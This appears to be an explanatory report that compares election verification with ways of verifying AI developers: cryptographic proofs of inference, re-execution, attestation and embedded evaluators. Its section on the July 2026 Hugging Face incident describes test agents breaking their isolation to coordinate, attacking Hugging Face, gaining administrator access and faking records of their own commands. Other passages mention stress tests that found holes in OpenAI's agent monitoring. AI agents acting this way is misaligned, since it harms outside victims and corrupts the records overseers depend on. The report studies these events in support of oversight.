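The hand count may still have persuaded some people. The survey wasn't limited to Georgia, and nobody knows how many more people would have doubted the result without it. But the count didn't end the dispute. In July 2026, the FBI told its field offices to assign more than 200 people to its investigation of Fulton County. The investigation had produced no charges by late November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (2026). The chair of the State Election Board called his own board's pursuit of the county's records a "waste of time, money and resources".

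### Venezuela's tally sheets

In Venezuela's presidential election of 28 July 2024, the evidence came from party witnesses. President Nicolás Maduro faced Edmundo González, who stood because the authorities had barred the opposition's leader, María Corina Machado. When voting ended, each polling station's voting machine printed a tally sheet, and party witnesses had a right to a copy. The opposition had organised witnesses across the country to collect these copies and send in scans.

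The electoral council declared Maduro the winner, by about 52% to 43% in its final figures. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published the results for each polling station. The opposition then posted tally sheets from about 83% of the country's roughly 30,000 polling stations. These sheets showed González with about 67% of the vote and Maduro with about 30%.

The missing sheets could not have reversed that result. If all polling stations are about the same size, González's 37-point lead at the other 83% is worth about 31 points nationally. Even if every voter at the missing 17% chose Maduro, that would subtract 17 points and leave González ahead by about 14.

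The sheets could have been forgeries, so others examined them. The Associated Press decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 sheets and found a similar lead for González. A panel of UN election experts reported that a sample of the sheets had all the security features of genuine ones. The Carter Center, which had observers in the country, said the election could not be considered democratic and later displayed original tally sheets at a meeting of the Organization of American States.

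Foreign governments divided mostly along political lines. The United States, Argentina and several other Latin American countries said González had won, and the European Parliament recognised him as the legitimate president. Brazil and Colombia, whose left-wing governments had been friendlier to Maduro, asked him to publish the full results. Russia, China, Cuba and Iran congratulated Maduro.

None of this moved the Venezuelans who controlled the state. The supreme court endorsed Maduro's victory, the military's leaders stayed loyal to him, and the security forces arrested about 2,000 people after protests. Prosecutors obtained a warrant for González's arrest, and he fled to Spain. Maduro began a new term in January 2025. He lost power a year later because US forces captured him, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over instead of González.

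In both Georgia and Venezuela, the outcome depended on whether officials and judges were willing to act against the losing candidate, not on public belief. Georgia's were willing, so Biden took office even though the evidence failed to convince many of the loser's supporters. In Venezuela, the evidence convinced much of the outside world, but the loser stayed in power because officials and judges would not act against him.

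### Who can act on the evidence

Different people can use different kinds of evidence. Election officials are the natural audience for a risk-limiting audit, because they can correct a wrong outcome before certifying it. If they refuse to do a full hand count that the law requires, someone else has to enforce the law.

Courts can order a recount or annul an election, and they must decide even when the public remains divided. States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections* (2026) found that 51% of Americans trusted courts a great deal or a fair amount to judge claims of election fraud. The gap between Democrats (57%) and Republicans (49%) was fairly small, which makes courts one of the few institutions whose reading of an audit might influence people in both parties.

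Foreign governments usually can't examine ballots, so they rely on observers' reports and published tally sheets. They can refuse to recognise a winner or impose sanctions, but most have other interests in the country to weigh.

The losing side is the hardest audience to convince, and cryptographic proofs have rarely been tested on it. The small US elections gave nobody much reason to dispute the result, so Estonia is a better test. After the 2023 parliamentary election, the nationalist party EKRE, which had done much worse online than on paper, challenged the internet vote. The Supreme Court rejected its complaints, but the party went on distrusting internet voting. Estonia's proofs of the count go mainly to auditors, so this case doesn't show whether a fully public bulletin board would have been more persuasive.

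A public bulletin board would have let Venezuelans check the national total without collecting paper from thousands of polling stations. But the electoral council, which withheld the results for each station, would have had to publish the board. The opposition had evidence because its witnesses left the stations with their own copies of the results.

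## What can cryptography prove about an AI system, and at what cost?

Unlike Venezuela's party witnesses, someone who sends a prompt to an AI company has no record of her own to check the reply against, and the reply doesn't show which model produced it. The company could have switched to a cheaper model, compressed the weights more than it advertised or cut the answer short, and the text might still look fine.

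Outsiders might want proof of three claims:

- A particular output came from a particular model.
- A published test score belongs to the model the company now offers.
- A training run used the data and computing power that the developer declared.

The first claim is the easiest to prove, and the second builds on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, says that it is feasible with current methods, and commercially useful, to prove which version of a model is running. With that proof, an auditor could tell whether the public is using the model she tested or a later version to which her results no longer apply.

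### From a prompt to a proof

A developer that wants to prove its model wrote a reply, without revealing the weights, goes through these steps:

1. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. A customer sends a prompt. The developer runs the model and returns the reply.
3. A program called the prover repeats the calculation, keeps the intermediate values and commits to them too.
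4. A hash function computes challenges from the commitments, as it does in an election, and the prover answers them. The answers make up the zero-knowledge proof.
5. The customer checks the proof against the prompt, the reply and the published commitment. She never needs the weights.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying weights by activations (the numbers that represent the text inside the network) and adding up the products. Many provers use a method called sumcheck, which lets someone confirm such a sum without redoing the addition.

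Suppose the weights are 2 and 3 and the activations are 4 and 1, so the sum is 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. As in the election examples, only the remainder after division by 23 matters.

1. The prover draws a line through each pair of numbers, with the first number at x = 0 and the second at x = 1. The weights lie on 2 + x and the activations on 4 − 3x.
2. It multiplies the two lines and sends the result, 8 − 2x − 3x². This equals 8 at x = 0 and 3 at x = 1, and the verifier confirms that 8 + 3 = 11.
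3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, where the formula gives −77, which is the same as 15.
4. The prover opens its commitments at that point. The weights' line gives 7 and the activations' line gives −11, or 12. Since 7 × 12 = 84, which leaves 15, the claim passes.

A prover that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a different formula in step 2. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of x, so a random choice from 23 values would expose the lie at least 21 times in 23. Real systems choose from far more values. Longer sums take more rounds, but each round halves the number of terms, so a million terms need only about 20 rounds.

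Some steps in a model aren't sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. For these steps, the designers prepare a table of valid input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

### Why the proof costs more than the answer

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a few reasons why these proofs need so much computation and memory. Manufacturers design AI chips for fast, imprecise arithmetic on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, whereas a proof needs exact remainders, often of numbers 256 bits long. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, then encode and hash them all. Proving a single fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The proof fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because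 the prover works through the model one layer at a time.

Proofs can also require many table lookups. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a prover that made about 108 billion lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes), or roughly 26 million per token.

Designers can speed up the arithmetic by using smaller remainders, but this gives a prover a new way to cheat. Modulo 23, 25 is the same as 2, so a prover could claim that 5 × 5 = 2 and pass the check. Sable uses remainders after division by about 2.1 billion, and Solberg had to prove for each kind of step that the numbers stay small enough to prevent this.

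Whole-number arithmetic causes a more practical problem. Developers normally run their models with rounded decimals, so the integer version is in effect a slightly different model. When Solberg converted Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. A customer might accept that loss, but the developer would have to serve the integer version to everyone who wants a proof.

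### What proofs of inference cost in 2026

The time needed to prove inference, the running of a trained model, has fallen fast. Early in 2025, *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that a cryptographic proof of a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to produce and 18 days to check. That is over 16 minutes of proving per token, roughly what zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed for one full pass through a large model. Newer systems can prove a whole reply at once instead of repeating that work for every token.

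On 2 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a free research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. The table combines results from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), Solberg, and Xia and colleagues. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, introduced the 2025 system, which works with GPT-2, a small, older model. A dash means these sources give no figure.

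| System | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Time to check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Under 200 kB | – | One A100 |
| zkGPT (2025) | 124 million | 21.8 s per inference | – | – | CPU server |
| DeepProve (2026) | 124 million | 174 tokens per minute at best | – | 1–3.7 s | CPU server |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | 19 s | One RTX PRO 6000 |
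| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion | 223 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB each | 17–21 s | One H100 |
| Attestable (2026) | 31 billion | 53 tokens per second | 4.4–7.9 MiB | – | One H100 |

The Attestable figures deserve the least weight. They come from the company's own blog post, and the company has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Some published speeds in this field are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for GPT-2 on graphics chips, which it describes as a projection from tests of much smaller components.

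Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. FlashProve is faster by a similar factor if only the active parameters count. Newer chips account for part of both speedups, and the systems don't prove the same thing. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and roughly 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

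Proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes about 50 times as long to prove a text as its own integer model takes to generate it, and about 90 times as long as fast conventional software. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary serving, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load its developers tested. At October 2026 rental prices, a Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

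FlashProve's speed of about 110 tokens per second comes from proving 24 requests together, so it doesn't show how long a single request takes. *Maverick* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. That delay would matter in a conversation, but not to an auditor who reads the proofs a week later.

A developer could commit to all of its replies and then prove only those that customers or an auditor picked at random. If it proved one reply in a thousand at 72 times the normal cost, its computing bill would rise by about 7%. As with ballot challenges, the developer must not know, when it generates a reply, whether it will have to prove that reply.

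### What exactly did the proof cover?

A customer who receives a valid proof still needs to know what it proves. In FlashProve's main test, each proof covered one new token, the one the integer model rated most likely. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers compared 192 replies from conventional software with the integer model's choices, and none matched at every token. An honest company that served the ordinary model would therefore fail a check that required every token to match.

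FlashProve also has a looser rule that covers a whole reply and tolerates some departures from the model's top choice. But the more departures a rule allows, the more easily a company could swap in a similar model. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which chatbots use to vary their answers, and that a reply someone cut short would pass as a complete one. Sable covers both by fixing the random numbers in advance and including the rule for when to stop.

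In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove replies from ordinary serving software without converting the model first. This would remove the mismatch, but so far the work comes from one independent researcher, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

The software can be wrong too, as the Swiss discovered in 2019. FlashProve includes a machine-checked proof that its protocol is sound, along with a slow verifier covered by that proof. The proof doesn't cover the fast verifier, which most people would use, although the two verifiers agreed on every test. Anthropic warns that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly. A bug in the prover is less dangerous to customers, because a sound verifier would reject a false proof, but the bug could leak the AI developer's weights.

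### Proving a test score

To prove a test score, a developer proves that the model produced each answer and that the score was calculated correctly from those answers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to package such proofs so that anyone can check that a score belongs to the committed weights. If the developer later proves that its public replies came from the same weights, customers know that they are using the model that earned the score. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) argues that proofs about different stages of the pipeline need to be easy to link in this way.

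In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first announces how she will score the model, then the developer commits to the weights, and then the auditor reveals the test questions. A developer who saw the questions before committing could train the model to answer them, so the auditor needs new questions for the next model.

Speed matters less here than in a conversation, because the developer has to prove each test only once. The full MMLU test has 14,042 questions, and the prompts in Solberg's sample averaged about 700 tokens. At Sable's best rate per token, proving the whole test would take one chip about 42 hours and cost about $105, assuming that short prompts cost no more per token than long ones. An AI company could easily afford that, but a company with secret weights would need a zero-knowledge system instead.

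### Proving a training run

Training is much harder to prove. At each step, the developer runs the model on some data, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the errors, and changes them. A complete proof has to cover every step and show that the data came from a dataset the developer had committed to.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
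| Kaizen (2024) | A training step | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes | – |
| Verifiable fine-tuning (2025) | A fine-tuning step | Size not reported | 17–31 s | Under 0.2 s for a full run |
| VeriLoRA | A fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 s | – |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | The finished model's score | 13 billion parameters | 131 s for the main operations | Under 0.5 s |

Xia and colleagues report the VeriLoRA figures, measured on an 80-gigabyte A100 chip. The second row comes from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which used two to four chips with 80 gigabytes each and produced a final proof of 4.1 MB. Both systems prove a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute because it leaves the large original model unchanged and trains only a small add-on. Even so, at 17 seconds a step, a run of 10,000 steps would take about two days to prove. Published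 results for training that changes every weight involve far smaller models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that a system called zkDL proved a training pass through a network of 10 million parameters within tens of seconds.

Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a three-month training run, the proof would take the same data centre 250 years. Liang and colleagues call it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques, so they prove only how well the finished model performs. They timed the main operations separately on a 40-gigabyte A100, and a complete proof would take longer. A proof of performance also can't show what data or how much computing power the developer used.

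Several groups want to fill that gap. At the May workshop, researchers from the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab discussed zero-knowledge proofs of how much computation a training run used. Even a perfect proof would apply only to the run the developer declared. A cryptographic commitment to the training data also doesn't show that the data was labeled honestly.

### Re-running a sample

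An auditor can avoid most of this overhead by repeating the original calculation. In sampled re-execution, the developer keeps a log of its prompts, replies and random numbers and commits to it. The auditor picks some entries at random, reruns them with the same weights, and compares the results. A sample of 300 replies has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry if 1% are false, by the formula for ballot challenges. For training, the developer can save the model at regular intervals, and the auditor can rerun some of those intervals, chosen at random.

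However, two honest runs may not give the same result. A chip that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. If it then adds another 4, it still has 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

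One solution is to accept small differences. The conference version of *TOPLOC* stores 258 bytes about the model's activations for every 32 tokens, and the auditor checks whether her own activations are close enough. In the paper's tests, this check detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, across several types of chip. These results don't rule out a cheat who designs a substitute to stay within the tolerance.

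Another solution is to remove the differences. The 2024 paper *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes training at higher precision than needed, rounding the intermediate results, and recording how to round the close cases. This method reproduced training exactly on three kinds of Nvidia chip, though the larger of the two models tested had only 117 million parameters. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a newer prototype that overcomes such differences during inference.

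Whoever repeats the work has to see the weights, so outsiders rely on a trusted intermediary. They also have to trust that the log is complete, since an auditor can't sample a reply that the developer never recorded. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes to protect the developer's secrets by repeating the work inside a monitored facility that confidential data never leaves. The design needs guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment is installed and wired correctly, but it doesn't need a chip that both sides trust.

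Customers can sometimes check the server's calculations themselves. For Maverick, the 400-billion-parameter Llama model, a customer's computer stores 3.3 gigabytes of precomputed data and checks the calculations as it receives them. The server does no extra work, but somebody has to prepare the data from the model's weights, so the method seems best suited to open models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also replace the full proof with a lighter check based on sampling.

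### Trusting the chip

Hardware attestation is faster than either proofs or re-execution, and companies already sell services that use it:

1. When the server starts, its chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that only it holds. The manufacturer vouches for that key.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
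4. If they match, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected part of that server can read it.

If the software also hashes the weights when it loads them, the signed statement can identify the model. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, has used attestation since 2024. An Apple device sends such a request only to a server that can attest that it is running software from a public list. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, as another production example. Anthropic has published research on the approach, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*.

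With these services, the company mainly promises customers that it can't read their prompts. An auditor could use the same signatures to find out which model is running, but only if the company tells her which hash belongs to the model she tested.

Customers have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they protect the keys. They also have to trust that nobody has physically attacked the chip. Current chips offer only limited protection against physical attacks, and the company under inspection usually keeps the servers in its own building. The AViD account says that existing systems are generally unsuitable for large-scale work with the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also describes attestation alone as probably insufficient against a government that controls the data centre.

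Attestation is the only one of these three methods with a clear record of use by ordinary customers. Cryptographic proofs have not reached that stage. Attestable describes its benchmarks as alpha results, according to noze. FlashProve's repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plan to add it to Claude, its commercial model.

### What the proofs leave out

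A proof that certain weights produced a reply doesn't show that the reply is true or safe. To prove that a model is safe, someone must first define safety precisely enough to turn it into arithmetic. Researchers can do this for narrow properties. *Certified but Private* (2026) gives zero-knowledge proofs that a secret network meets a stated guarantee. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, with three layers of 20 units each, the proof took 45 seconds. Nobody has a comparably precise definition of safety for a chatbot that might help someone build a weapon.

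*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has the same problem. Ideally, governments would allow a potentially dangerous system only after approving a detailed argument that it is safe. The science of AI safety is too undeveloped for that, so the report uses limits on training computation instead. Inspectors can measure computation, but a model trained below the limit could still be dangerous.

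A cryptographic proof can show that a model scored 95% on a safety test, but experts still have to decide, as with any test score, whether the questions cover the ways people might misuse the model.

A proof about a declared model cannot show that the developer has no other models. In early 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public because it could help people carry out cyberattacks. Even if every public reply from Claude had come with a proof, those proofs would have shown outsiders nothing about how Anthropic used Mythos internally.

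For this reason, proposals for international agreements rely on more than cryptography. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper by Mauricio Baker, of the research organisation RAND, and colleagues, describes six layers of verification, some built into chips, some outside them and some based on people. Chips would sign certificates describing the work they had done, and inspectors would re-run part of it. Power sensors and devices on the network cables would help to reveal undeclared work. Whistleblower programmes would let staff report what the equipment didn't detect.

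At the May workshop, Baker also outlined how cryptography could help guard against hidden work inside a data centre. The operator would answer challenges about what its chips hold in memory, or prove that it had erased the rest, which would leave little room for an undeclared model. The method would still work only in data centres that the inspectors knew about.

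## Who checks AI developers now, and what may they see?

Most outsiders who check AI developers today are trusted intermediaries, who work in the developer's offices, read its records and test its models. None of the arrangements below appears to require a developer to supply cryptographic evidence, such as a commitment to its records or a zero-knowledge proof about a model. Most are also voluntary, so the developer decides who gets access and what they may see.

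### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it named the first team, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. Anthropic's explanation is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything behind its decisions, because some of the information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive.

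Anthropic has given six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

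Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and says they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets this standard fairly easily. Its *Featured Research* page says it takes no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Funders committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. But METR still needs the companies' permission for inside access.

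METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is an early example of how much redactions matter. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that something is missing, but they can't weigh it themselves. This is a serious limitation because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

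Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report under these lowest-level terms. If an evaluator at this level publishes nothing, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it had nothing to report or Anthropic refused permission.

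### OpenAI's pilots

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
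- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

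Transluce works with OpenAI under tighter terms than METR does with Anthropic. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and it can say whether redactions affected its conclusions.

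Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large gap, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models. The public won't get the unredacted findings, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will.

Apollo faces a different restriction on what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. Under the rule quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Attestation here means a statement by the company, not the chip-based kind. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

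Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* also reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

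Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, which supports his argument. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

Even limited access can uncover problems. METR's list of updates describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, stress-tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own). They found several new vulnerabilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix such problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but less so for a finding that the public needs before a model's release.

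### What governments can require

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, often before their release. Taxpayers, not developers, fund it, but it relies on developers for access because no UK law makes them hand over a model. The institute publishes some of its results.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the EU AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, ask for access to a model and its source code, and evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. It must protect trade secrets, which limits what the public will learn. The powers apply to models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

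Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The audits' value will depend heavily on who picks the auditors and what they can publish. If developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, the auditors will have a reason to keep their clients happy. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors, which can help people find out who an auditor is but doesn't by itself give auditors access to anything.

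The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic says its signatories pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the pilots satisfy the accord, which suggests that the accord requires little.

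In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Each side in a US civil case can normally demand documents and testimony from the other, so the state's lawyers could obtain internal messages that OpenAI's assessors can't read, although a judge may keep them confidential.

The table compares the continuing arrangements. A dash means that the sources don't say who pays.

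| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can inspect | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's funders | Most internal systems | Its findings, with redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | – | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | – | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions |
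| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts | Findings on released models, with redactions |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, with the developer's consent | UK government | What the developer agrees to provide | Selected results |
| European Commission | The Commission | EU | Documents, models and source code | Findings that don't reveal trade secrets |

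### What can readers of the Hugging Face report check?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account.

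Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's plans to prevent another one. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed METR to quote only 30 pieces of the agents' reasoning word for word.

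The table shows how far a reader can check some of the main findings.

| Finding | METR's evidence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve as intended | The benchmark's authors estimate 30–40% | The authors' published paper |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Agents' transcripts and messages | Hugging Face's own published timeline |
| About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files | METR's analysis of a copy of the message board from OpenAI | Nothing directly |
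| The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked | About 1,300 transcripts | A few quotations and paraphrases |
| OpenAI had not redacted the transcripts | OpenAI's word; METR noticed no signs of redaction | Nothing |
| METR missed no critical steps between 26 June and 6 July | OpenAI's word, plus one transcript | Nothing |

Evidence from outside OpenAI and METR supports the first two findings. Hugging Face's evidence is especially useful because it was the victim and has its own records. OpenAI's separate report is weaker confirmation because it drew partly on METR's investigation. METR didn't see that report before publication or check its claims.

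METR tested some of the material OpenAI gave it by drawing 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check couldn't reveal anything missing from both.

METR's investigation changed when it got more data. On its first two visits it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR complained that they were incomplete, and OpenAI invited it back to examine a much larger set. Until then the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing the extra data, but it could have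 refused.

According to The Decoder, METR considers that a thorough investigation requires complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. METR got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, and how the misbehaviour arose during training was out of scope.

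METR also couldn't be sure that the records were intact. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. METR mentions no cryptographic check in its description of the data.

If OpenAI had published a commitment to each day's messages, METR could have detected any later changes. But a commitment would also have preserved records that were false from the start. METR found that agents had faked records of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot.

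There was too much text for three people to read, so they had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate lies but says it might have missed some. It caught ordinary mistakes. In one case, an agent left a large amount of data out of a chart. Readers can't repeat the analysis with a different model because OpenAI hasn't published the transcripts.

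METR is unusually open about its incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell what those judgement calls changed.

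## What does the voting history predict for AI?

AI developers have so far chosen much as election officials did, letting in a few outside observers instead of publishing proofs. Whether that lasts depends partly on whether the officials' reasons for avoiding cryptography also apply to AI, and several don't.

### Reasons that weaken

A verifiable election needs many ordinary people to look up their codes, and most of them don't. This problem hardly matters for AI, because one competent checker can verify all of a developer's proofs. A regulator could hire five cryptographers to do this, and software on a customer's phone could check which model answered her.

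Difficult mathematics is also a smaller obstacle for AI than for voting. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) still objects that the average voter will almost certainly not understand how end-to-end checks work, and proposes a scheme without cryptography. This objection is serious in an election because every citizen has a claim to check the result, but few people would claim the same right over a training run. However, a minister or a company's board has to act on the proof, and they may prefer an expert they can question to a calculation they can't follow.

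The biggest difference between elections and AI is that AI has no equivalent of the paper ballot. Appel and Stark (2020) require convincing evidence that the ballots stayed intact until the end of the audit, and seals and custody logs can provide it. A developer's records are files that its staff can edit, and after the Hugging Face attack, METR couldn't rule out that OpenAI's agents had edited some of the company's records. A cryptographic commitment would expose later edits and takes very little computation compared with a zero-knowledge proof, so it is probably the cryptographic tool with the best chance of early use.

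AI developers have a cheap alternative to cryptographic verification, which is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Ballot secrecy prevents election officials from showing observers how each person voted, but Anthropic may show METR almost anything it likes. By giving six evaluators laptops and desks, a developer can get much of the credibility it wants without changing how it trains or serves a model. Cryptography therefore has to compete with evaluators who have staff-level access, much as it had to compete with paper ballots in elections.

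### Reasons that persist

Failed checks will still cause disputes, but some will be easier to settle. Keeler and Smyth explain that if the verification procedure always accepts an honest count, a failed check of the tally must be the tallier's fault. An AI developer is in the tallier's position because it alone produces the proofs, and there is no voter who might have misremembered her choice. But a failed check shows that the developer is at fault only if honest developers always pass, and FlashProve's strict check would fail an honest company that served the ordinary version of its model.

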